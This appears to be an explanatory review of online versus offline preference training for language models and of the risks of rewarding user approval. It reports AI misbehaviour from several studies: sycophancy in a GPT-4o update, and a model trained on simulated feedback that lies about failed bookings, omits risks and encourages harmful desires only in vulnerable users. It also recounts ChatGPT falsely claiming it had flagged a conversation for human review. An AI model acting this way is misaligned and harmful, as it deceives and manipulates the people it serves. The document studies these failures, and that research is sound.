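New replies take only computation to generate, but new human judgments take people's time and, if they come from live users, expose those users to an untested model. An automatic checker provides new, reliable judgments without human effort, but only for tasks such as math and code.

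### The same judgments, with and without fresh replies

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, based online and offline training on the same preference judgments. They took pairs of summaries and assistants' replies from four public datasets of human preferences. A model with 11 billion parameters replaced the human raters and relabeled all the pairs, so its preferences could also serve as the ground truth for new replies. Offline training used these pairs directly. Online training used them to build a smaller preference model, which then judged new replies from the policy. Both methods used the same loss.

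Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, and generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers had tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so poor tuning doesn't explain the gap. They tested five other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The online run covers more replies | Save all its replies and judgments, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on one dataset |
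| The logged replies are poor | Train offline on replies from the finished online model | No better than the original pairs |
| The preference model judges better than the offline policy | Compare skill at judging with skill at writing | It did judge better, but better judges did not write better |
| The loss function is at fault | Only imitate the winning replies | A gap remained on two of three datasets |
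| The models are too small | Use policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The coverage result is the most surprising. The shuffled data contained every reply the online model had learned from, but losing the order removed most of the benefit. In the online run, each judgment was about a reply the model was likely to write at that point in training. A little shuffling did no harm, so the replies don't have to match the model's current behavior exactly.

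Coverage still matters. The saved replies come from the online model as it trained, and a model that learns from them in a different order may start producing replies they don't cover. Coverage also explained more of the gap in some conditions. When the models only imitated winning replies, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as training online. On two of three tasks, larger models trained on the shuffled data also got closer to the online result.

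### Why judging may be easier than writing

Online training's advantage is puzzling because neither the reward model nor the fresh replies add any information from humans. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that online and offline training should produce the same model under ideal conditions, including perfect optimization and a reward model that can represent exactly the same judgments as the policy.

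They then tested this on Reddit summaries, using DPO for both approaches so only the data differed. The online version wrote 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human judgments, and trained on the best and worst. Its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version's, and the gap stayed about the same when both had only a fraction of the judgments. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training made almost no difference, so the advantage didn't come simply from having more examples.

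Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that judging is often easier to learn than writing. In their example of a maze, a judge only has to recognize routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but someone walking through the maze has to know which way to turn at every point. A modest number of human judgments may therefore be enough to train a good judge but not a good writer. The judge can then guide the writer through as many attempts as the company can afford.

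If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this on two such tasks. For two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. The other task rewarded overlap with a particular person's summary, so a perfect judge would have to know that summary and could copy it. Online training brought no improvement on this task.

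Both results fit the explanation but could have other causes. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement of any kind, and a reward model that can't predict a person's exact words would be a poor guide for any learner. The main evidence also comes from one task and one family of small models.

A mismatch between the model and the data can also create a gap. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) finds a gap when the student model could not represent the expert's behavior. When it could, offline imitation matched the expert, so online training had nothing to add. This matters when a company trains a small model on a large model's replies.

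*Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), which trained a model to write Python from stored examples, traces some of the instability of offline training to a similar mismatch, in which the model strongly preferred different tokens from those in the data. A few hours of offline training on a single GPU still improved the model substantially. The paper suggests that adding the model's own samples during training could improve it further.

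### How old can the replies be?

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a model needs to generate fresh replies during training, since doing so after every update is slow. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on math problems scored by a checker, and separately on WildChat requests scored by a reward model. The offline version also learned from its own replies, but it wrote them all before training began. The other versions differed in how often they updated the copy of the model that writes replies. GRPO, in the last row, is a policy-gradient method that reinforces replies scoring above the average for their prompt.

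| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, refreshed every update | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

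Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's gain on Math500, 46% on ArenaHard and 24% on AlpacaEval. Occasional refreshes recovered nearly all of the rest. The largest shortfall, on ArenaHard with a refresh every 10 updates, almost disappeared when a different model judged the answers (59.4 versus 60.1). But refreshing only every 100 updates made training on the WildChat requests too unstable to use.

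None of this required live users, so any company with a good reward model and enough computing power can get much of what offline training misses. But training on fresh replies helps only with what the reward model rewards. Online training on the WildChat requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

Other studies measure how stale replies can get, where staleness is roughly the number of updates since the model wrote them. In *ECHO-2* (2026), results stayed within about 5% of those with no delay when staleness was at most 6, but training could become unstable at 11. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates per batch of replies rose from 4 to 16. Stale replies can still be worth using because they save time. In *RLAX* (2025), raising the staleness limit from 16 to 32 cut the average step from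 75 seconds to 45, and reward rose faster per hour. The paper concludes that the right limit depends on the task.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found a useful signal even in very old replies, at a staleness of 1,024. Training on these replies did harm mainly by lowering the probability of replies that the current model had already almost stopped giving. The usual clipping of importance weights prevented some of this harm but also discarded much of the useful signal. DPO doesn't require replies from the current model, which may be why Lanchantin and colleagues could wait 100 updates on math.

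### How old can the judgments be?

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy starts writing replies unlike those that people judged. Nie and colleagues at Meta measured this with the company's social chatbots. They trained a series of reward models from September to December 2024, adding a new batch of annotators' judgments each time. In one type of test, annotators chatted with a character and chose between two replies at each turn. The September reward model predicted 61% of the choices in its own batch, but only 50% to 51% in the October, November and December batches, about the same as guessing. The next reward model, whose training data included the October batch, predicted 64% of the choices in that batch.

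So the judgments lost most of their value within about a month. With fixed conversations the decline was smaller, from 73% to between 56% and 58%. The characters and the product were also changing, so new replies may not be the only cause.

Logged conversations also become outdated. In a live A/B test, Nie and colleagues compared two models trained from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier models. Compared with the version trained on older conversations, the version trained on recent ones increased use per active user by 10.6% and the share of time periods in which people used the product by 1.6%. Both figures measure engagement rather than how much the model helped people.

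*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) varied how fresh the judgments were. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind and used a larger model to simulate the human rater. The offline version learned from the rater's choices between the starting model's replies. A second version restarted training every 25,600 choices and collected the next ones on its new replies. A third updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 choices, and a fourth also selected which pairs of replies to show the rater.

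All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The fourth method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, extrapolating well beyond their data. The simulated rater answered instantly and had one consistent set of preferences, unlike a population of users. The online versions also included a small adjustment that stopped training from collapsing, so fresh data wasn't the only difference from offline training.

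Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, offer a theoretical reason for the advantage. The first batch of judgments moves the policy closer to the ideal one. Replies from the improved policy then cover the ideal policy better, so the next batch is more informative. In their simplified model, the number of judgments needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as

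$$\underbrace{\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{one fixed log}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{C \ln \frac{1}{\varepsilon}}_{\text{a new batch after each update}}$$

Halving the error takes four times as many judgments with a fixed log, but with refreshing, each halving takes only the same number of extra judgments. This result assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy and that each batch is large enough to begin with. Kim and colleagues also prove that two rounds are enough if the company chooses very carefully which replies to compare. Refreshing also did better in their experiments on language models.

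### Train, deploy and log again

A company doesn't have to choose between one old log and continuous training on live users. It can alternate:

1. Train a reward model on the log, then train the policy on fresh replies that the reward model scores.
2. Test the new policy offline, then on a small share of users.
3. Release it, and record its replies, their probabilities and people's reactions.
4. Collect judgments on a sample of the new replies, add them to the log and start again.

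The evidence suggests refreshing the model's replies every few updates, or every few dozen where training remains stable, and the human judgments with each major release. Meta's schedule was close to this, with eight new versions of its chatbot model in about nine months. Cursor's five-hour cycle is far faster, but few companies have enough users for that. A company can check whether it has waited too long by collecting a few hundred new judgments and testing how well its reward model predicts them.

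*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) tested a simple version of the loop on planning problems, training each generation of a 4-billion-parameter model on valid solutions from earlier generations. Within five generations, performance more than doubled in every domain tested. The paper warns that if users select a model's outputs, for example by sharing only some of them, the next model in effect trains on a reward that nobody designed.

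Repeating the loop doesn't guarantee that the log will contain new kinds of replies. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training remains limited by what the model produces. If the support desk's new policy always gives B, next month's log will contain only B. The desk therefore needs to explore by deliberately sending a small share of replies that it doesn't currently believe are the best.

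Suppose the desk handles 100,000 cases a month and splits 2% of them evenly among four untested replies. Each reply gets 500 trials, enough to estimate its success rate to within about four percentage points. For a policy that always gives one of these replies, $C$ falls from infinity to 200. If the four replies solve 20 percentage points fewer cases than B on average, the exploration leaves 400 more customers a month without a solution, or 0.4% of the total.

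A language model can't try every possible reply, so it has to explore selectively. Asghari and colleagues had the model write 16 replies to each prompt and used 100 small networks to predict which of any two replies the rater would choose. They asked the rater to compare the pair on which the networks disagreed most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, comparing "positive" with "Neutral" was informative, while comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would have taught the model almost nothing. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes a similar approach, giving the model a bonus for kinds of replies that past comparisons have rarely included.

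These methods select replies that the system can learn from, but those replies can still be bad. Paid raters can judge a bad reply without anyone relying on it, whereas a customer might follow its advice. With live users, it is safer to explore only options that experts already consider reasonable, as NJFun's designers did.

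## What goes wrong when user approval becomes the goal?

Fresher data and better exploration help only if the reward measures the right thing. User approval is a risky choice because people can be pleased with a reply that hasn't helped them. Levine touched on this risk when he said reinforcement learning could be used to train customer service systems to fix a customer's problem, or at least to convince the customer that it was fixed.

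Levine also warned that the same methods could train bots for advertising, sales or disinformation, probably much more effectively than maximum likelihood training. Levine didn't think persuasion was always bad. A good tutor may make a lesson seem more interesting than it is, and a good support agent may persuade a customer to try one more fix. For the harmful cases, Levine hoped researchers would learn to infer a bot's aims from its conversations, much as image forensics identifies fake pictures. About two years later, OpenAI unintentionally made ChatGPT too eager to please.

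### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update combined many small changes that engineers had tested separately, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI already combined several rewards, for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's assessment that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." (Sycophancy here means excessive agreement or flattery.)

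This can happen even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while a model of the thumbs ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.6. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, the totals are 0.75 and 0.80, so the flattering reply scores higher. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, training on the main reward alone would multiply the odds of the frank reply over the flattering one by about 7. Training on the combined reward would instead multiply the odds of the flattering reply over the frank one by about 2.7.

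Changes that look harmless separately can also add up. If the frank reply's total starts 0.1 above the flattering reply's, and three changes each shift the difference by 0.04 toward flattery, the frank reply still leads by 0.02 after any two changes but trails by 0.02 after all three.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease, relying on the evaluations and the A/B test.

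OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI, which changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

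OpenAI published no measurements, and its explanation of the cause is tentative because it had changed several things at once. The tests' failure is easier to explain. The A/B test looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it largely measured what the new reward encouraged. Testing ten times as many users would only have shown more precisely how much they liked the update. Logs of the same ratings would have had the same limitation, however well engineers corrected them for coverage and confounding. These methods can estimate how much approval a model will get, but they can't establish whether approval is the right goal.

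The testers noticed something the metrics didn't measure. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results are good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, a trial phase with volunteers.

### Learning which users to manipulate

The April update affected so many people that OpenAI noticed within days. A model that misbehaved with only a few users would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval could produce such a model. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ratings from simulated users, using KTO, the method for yes-or-no feedback. After each round of training, the updated model produced new conversations for the next round.

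| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip, with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To say the booking had worked, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A user who tries it and enjoys it at first | To leave out the risks |
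| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The original model had been through safety training, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

Not everyone would realistically reward such replies, especially in therapy, so in that setting 98% of the simulated users gave sensible feedback and only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not say that the vulnerable users were gullible. It gave harmful encouragement to the vulnerable 2% and appropriate advice to everyone else.

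The objective explains why such a small group is enough. If a share $q$ of users is vulnerable, the expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r \mid \text{other users}\right] + q\,\mathbb{E}\left[r \mid \text{vulnerable users}\right]$$

A model that can distinguish the groups can maximize each term separately, so the replies that earn the most approval from vulnerable users are the same whether $q$ is 50% or 2%. A smaller group only gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

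Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores often stayed the same even when all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded them, the trained model's scores matched the original model's.

In one of two remedies they tried, the researchers mixed examples from safety datasets into the training data. This reduced the harmful behavior only a little, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. It also improved the benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

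They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

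Reading the therapy model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either, because the reasoning it wrote before harmful replies almost always justified them as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerabilities into the simulated users' instructions, and they call their harmful-advice setting unrealistic. Repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. The results show what training can do if a few users reward harmful replies, but not how many users would reward them.

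A chatbot can mislead some people for a long time. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analyzed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user named Allan Brooks. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks for nearly a month to believe that he had to save the world. When he realized what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which encouraged him in one of its generic replies to give bad responses a thumbs-down.

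The case doesn't show that training on user ratings caused the behavior. But a company that measured success by time spent or return visits would have counted most of that month as a success for ChatGPT, and a user who still believes what the chatbot has told him has little reason to give it a thumbs-down.

### How much flattery do people want?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people giving advice did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

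The researchers then compared flattering replies with more critical ones in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the flattering replies.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
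|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants rated the quality of its replies 9% higher. Neither a neutral tone nor labeling the reply as AI weakened the effect on their judgment, so making a chatbot sound less gushing would probably not solve the problem. The experiments measured what people said they would do after one reply or conversation, not whether they later apologized or came back to the chatbot.

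Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result using a larger set of tasks. They asked 1,510 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, talked to a more flattering version, or decided without AI.

On average, 62% of the points raised by the ordinary chatbot supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it moved the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further apart. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot's advice was biased but still informative. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot improved participants' accuracy by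 0.12 standard deviations.

With the more flattering version, 77% of the points supported the participant, and people's decisions no longer moved significantly closer together. So the extra flattery removed most of the effect without pushing people apart. Participants found this version slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference could be due to chance.

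The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether people like flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with a deliberately critical alternative, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with even more flattery. The tasks also differed, and people may want support more in a quarrel than in an investment decision. Both results are consistent with approval rising with flattery up to a point and then falling.

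If so, training on approval won't increase flattery without limit. But the amount of flattery people like best can still be more than is good for them. This amount probably also differs from person to person, and Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to treat different users differently.

### Where newer models stand

Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading ones available in September 2026. All gave more arguments for the side the user leaned toward than against it. This imbalance has not changed significantly since 2024 (−0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.77).

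The Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский, November 2026) describes a less encouraging Stanford study. Researchers retested 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models released since mid-2024. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but the tendency to agree with users was one of three that had grown stronger. The studies used different prompts and measures, so both could be right.

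Sycophancy also depends on how long the user persists. *SPINE* (2026) measures how often models give in to users who keep pressing a false claim or a stereotype. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Terra had given in on 0% after five turns and 20% after 25, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 9% to 21%. On a different set, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 50% to 92%. A short test would therefore make all three look more reliable than they are in a long argument.

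Most of these tests also query models through a developer interface instead of the product people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that the consumer version can have extra instructions and moderation, which may change its replies.

Language models can be sycophantic even before they are trained on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Even the models trained only to predict text tended to defer to a claim in the user's question. They rarely dropped an earlier answer when the user objected, but every model with later training did. Later training usually includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so this difference doesn't prove that rewards for approval caused the change.

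### Users or paid annotators?

Paid annotators could judge the replies instead. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot to earn hearts, object that annotators are a proxy too, because they follow researchers' guidelines and may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. An annotator can tell whether a recipe is clear, but usually doesn't know what the user has in the kitchen. Han and colleagues claim only that hearts come from the people the chatbot is supposed to serve, not that they measure satisfaction directly.

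Annotators have an important advantage over users as judges of a model's replies. Williams and colleagues explain that the model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves, which the model can exploit. The advantage shrinks when annotators chat with the model themselves. Annotators can also be fooled as a group. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training on people's judgments led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

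Annotators also have less personal stake in the answer than users do. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the Reddit posters had asked strangers whether they were in the wrong, and the strangers said yes. Strangers have less reason than the poster to want a comforting answer, although they hear only one side of the story.

Users are therefore better judges of whether a reply met their needs, while annotators are better judges of its accuracy and possible harms, if they have time to check. Neither can detect a failed booking from the conversation alone, but a company can show annotators the booking system's records. It could also have them review a sample of replies that users liked, including some from long conversations with people who seem vulnerable. If annotators often objected to these replies, the company would know that its reward for approval was unsafe.

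### What the safeguards achieve

Meta's experiment is the best evidence on combining user approval with rewards for other goals. Both versions trained to earn hearts from users also had separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, but they were still less helpful and slightly less safe than the baseline. Safety fell partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. Filtering such examples out of the heart data helped only marginally.

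Separate rewards reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Meta limited it by trying different reward weights and comparing the results. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company has to repeat this check whenever it combines several changes, even if it tested each one separately. Ignoring approval of unhelpful replies, as Han and colleagues suggest for future work, might be safer than adding up the scores, but it would require a helpfulness score that the model can't easily exploit.

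One alternative to user approval is to reward later or independent outcomes. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, a reward based on the airline's records would not reward the model for lying or for discouraging the trip. But it would encourage the model to sell people trips they don't want, which is close to Levine's warning about sales bots. Counting only trips that people don't cancel would help, but it would delay the reward.

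Kongsilp's year-long simulation supports training on real outcomes. Models that learned from the true results of shopping tasks kept most of their gains, while those that learned from failed tasks where the user had said thanks got worse. Nobody has run a comparable test with real customers. Many conversations also have no result that a company can look up. A company could ask users a week after advising them about a quarrel whether the advice had helped, but people who have convinced themselves that they were right might say yes even if it hadn't.

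**Frozen judges.** A judge that stays fixed during training can't learn users' preference for flattery. Williams and colleagues used a fixed judge as a filter, and it reliably rejected lies about bookings, but the model had many rounds to find behavior that passed the filter. A fixed judge also becomes outdated, as Meta's older reward models did within about a month. Someone has to keep looking for new problems and update the judge, much as Cursor's engineers changed their reward when Composer began avoiding difficult edits.

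**Limits on drift.** The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how much protection the penalty gives. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every reply

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.2, training can make a reply at most 148 times as likely, so a reply that the reference model gives once in 10,000 times can rise to no more than 1.5%. This limit is useful protection against behavior that was already very rare. But if each new release becomes the reference for the next, the limit after two rounds is about 22,000 times, which is too high to restrict that reply at all.

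Flattery is already common in the reference model's replies, so the penalty restrains it much less. Suppose the reference model flatters 30% of the time and replies frankly otherwise. If flattery earns a reward 0.3 higher, the best policy with the same $\beta$ flatters 66% of the time. Meta's training included a KL penalty, and its chatbot still learned to say unnecessary goodbyes.

Measuring average drift can also miss harm to a small group. If a model's replies to 2% of users have a KL divergence of 20 from the reference model and its other replies don't change, the average is only 0.4. To detect such harm, a company would have to measure drift separately for different kinds of users and read the conversations where drift is largest.
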